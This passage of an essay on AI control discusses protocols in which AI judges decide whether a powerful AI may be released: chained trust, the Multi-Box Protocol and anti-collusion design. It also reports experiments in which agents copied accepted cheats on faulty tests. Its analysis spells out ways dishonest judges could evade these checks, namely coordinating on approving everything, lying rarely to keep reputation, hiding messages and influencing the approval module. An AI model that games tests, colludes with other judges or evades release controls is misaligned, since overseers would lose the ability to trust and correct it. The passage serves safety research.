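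Gorbett and colleagues also describe an easy way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The examiner asks each judge separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both judges accept both claims, they must share at least one mistake. A laboratory could ask its judges whether a system is safe to release and whether it is unsafe. This catches judges that contradict themselves, but a judge that consistently calls a dangerous system safe will pass.

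### A chain of AIs

A laboratory could arrange judges in a chain instead of side by side. Stuart Armstrong's *Chaining God*, which the Alignment Forum dates to 2007, proposes this for an AI far beyond human understanding. A modest AI that people can understand and trust checks a slightly more capable one, which checks the next, and so on up to the most powerful. Armstrong said in a seminar abstract that the approach reduces the hard problem of making an AI friendly to "the somewhat easier problem of trust".

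Armstrong (2008) says in *Chaining God* that we are clueless at predicting the consequences of certain decisions but good at judging whether a consequence is acceptable. The top AI would therefore predict the consequences of a proposed moral system, and people would still decide whether they wanted them. In the same message, he asked readers to help with the section listing ways the paper could be wrong.

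In a chain, a single wrong verdict can ruin every verdict above it, because an untrustworthy AI's opinion of the next one is worthless. A unanimous committee doesn't have this weakness, since a dangerous system gets past it only if every judge is wrong. If each of ten links has an independent 1 percent chance of trusting an AI it should not, the chance of at least one such mistake is nearly 10 percent. Smaller steps between AIs should make each verdict easier, but they also require more verdicts.

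According to LessWrong, Armstrong acknowledged that development would be slow, because each AI could be only as advanced as the one below it could understand, and that the chain would learn only from the values people hold now. He thought this approach was unlikely to lead to anything near the best possible future, but he was aiming for a very good one, reached without killing anybody.

### The Multi-Box Protocol

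Armstrong's chain begins with people, but *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) removes them from the decision. Several boxed superintelligences decide which of them may leave, and no human reads what they write, so they cannot fool or persuade a human. Negozio compares the method to that of a professor whose students claim to have missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks which tyre it was. Honest students will give the same answer, but liars who have not prepared one probably won't.

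The protocol works as follows:

1. Its operators put several very different superintelligences in separate boxes. They cannot communicate with people or directly with one another, and can only post certain kinds of submission to a shared system.
2. Each one tries to make itself aligned, meaning that it wants what people would want it to. To change its own software or hardware, it must submit a request. The others vote on whether the change would make it more able or willing to escape.
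3. When it considers itself aligned, it submits a proof in ordinary language. Outside monitors attach a description of its current hardware and software, which it cannot edit.
4. The others judge the proof without seeing one another's verdicts.
5. A program compares everyone's past verdicts and finds the largest set of superintelligences that usually agree with one another. Negozio calls this the consistent group, and the protocol treats its majority view as the truth.
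6. Those that judged correctly by this standard gain reputation, and the rest lose it. Any that the group finds hiding messages in its submissions is terminated at once, and whoever reported it gains an extremely large reward.
7. A superintelligence leaves its box when it has a high reputation and several others with high reputations have accepted its proof. After the first release, one that is already free also checks each later candidate.

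Negozio proves that, under certain assumptions, the program will pick out the honest judges. Two honest judges who are each wrong 10 percent of the time agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, of submissions. He assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time, as if by tossing a coin. With ten superintelligences, 200 submissions and a required agreement of 66 percent, his formula gives a chance of at least 98.9 percent that the group contains all the honest judges and no others.

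The protocol relies mostly on the coin-tossing assumption, which its own rewards undermine. A dishonest superintelligence that wants to leave needs a high reputation, so it should judge correctly nearly all the time and lie only when it matters. If it is otherwise as accurate as the honest judges and lies about one submission in 20, it will agree with each of them about 79 percent of the time, which is enough to join the group.

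Dishonest judges might also agree without communicating. Negozio argues that isolated liars would not settle on the same falsehood, because there are infinitely many false definitions of alignment and only one true one. But they don't need a definition to agree, because "approve everything" is an obvious policy for any judge that wants to get out. If six of the ten judges adopt it, they agree perfectly and outnumber the honest four, so the protocol treats their view as the truth.

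He argues that secret messages are not a problem because nobody receives a message that nobody detects. This overlooks messages that only the intended reader can recognise. That reader could earn a large reward by reporting the message, but might expect to gain more from having the sender as an ally.

Negozio admits several limits. He doesn't explain how to build superintelligences, make them differ enough or confine them physically. Running many of them would take enormous computing power, and more boxes make it more likely that at least one fails. Early on, there are too few verdicts to identify a consistent group, and after many releases there may be too few judges left. If no superintelligence can make itself fully aligned, the process runs forever.

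### Would the judges collude?

Most of these schemes need judges that do not collude with the boxed system or with one another. Drexler argued in his 2019 report that designers can prevent such collusion, and he has since republished the argument with new comments as *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He recalls that Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea in about 1990.

Drexler argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that communicate freely, see what the others do and interact repeatedly, especially if a partial conspiracy is enough. So a designer should use many AIs with different histories and opposed tasks, restrict their communication, and give each only the information its task requires. The models should stay fixed and answer each question with no memory of earlier rounds. Any single critic should be able to expose a deception. Drexler points out that good engineers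 would want most of this anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics also produce better answers.

For the drug search, this might mean sending each plan to several critics that have never exchanged messages and whose only task is to find flaws. The approval module would receive their objections before deciding.

These precautions might fail if every critic would gain from the system's release, because sufficiently clever critics could each work out that the others would cooperate. Drexler's design is much stronger if the critics have nothing to gain. Ensuring this depends on keeping their goals small, and a laboratory has the same problem with its planner.

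In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models, Vaid tested whether cheating can spread without a conspiracy. Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their colleagues' earlier work, which showed whether each piece had been accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat there, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

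Rejecting the cheat only weakly deterred other agents from copying it. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Even after the AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

After an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat, 20 percent of agents cheated if nobody had yet marked the cheat as accepted, and 82 percent did if someone already had.

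Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall share of cheating agents at 12 percent after three rounds, instead of the 30 percent it would otherwise have reached.

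These agents did not collude in Drexler's sense, since they had no secret agreement or common plan. They copied what seemed to work and what the system seemed to allow. Most of them were also copies of one model and could see one another's work, conditions Drexler recommends avoiding, so the experiments do not refute him. But he expected sensible engineers to avoid those conditions, and developers now build teams of identical agents around shared records because it is convenient.

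The results may not apply to other settings. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that another agent's cheat had been accepted. A laboratory could therefore choose its judges partly by how they behave after seeing other agents cheat, which it cannot learn by testing each one alone.

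### Who checks the judge?

Someone has to decide whether an approval module is fit to judge the AI's release. An engineer chooses the module's model, writes its instructions and selects what it may read. If that engineer can replace the module without asking anyone, the engineer is the real gatekeeper, even if the module makes all the day-to-day decisions. The AI could then try to persuade the engineer, who may not realise that they are guarding anything.

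Adding a second module to check the first doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must then check the second. The Multi-Box Protocol doesn't solve it either. Negozio leaves open how often judges must agree, how much reputation a candidate needs and how many others must accept its proof. Anyone who sets those numbers, or can alter the program that applies them, can make release easy or impossible.

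The checks have to end somewhere, and it is best to end with something people can examine completely. A short program that blocks every transfer unless two named people approve it is a better last check than a very capable AI that nobody understands. AI judges can still do most of the reading for those two people and look for flaws in the plan.

To find out who controls a system's release, a laboratory can list everyone and everything able to change the approval module, its instructions or the information it receives. If the planner is on that list, it can arrange its own approval, so the module is not an independent check.
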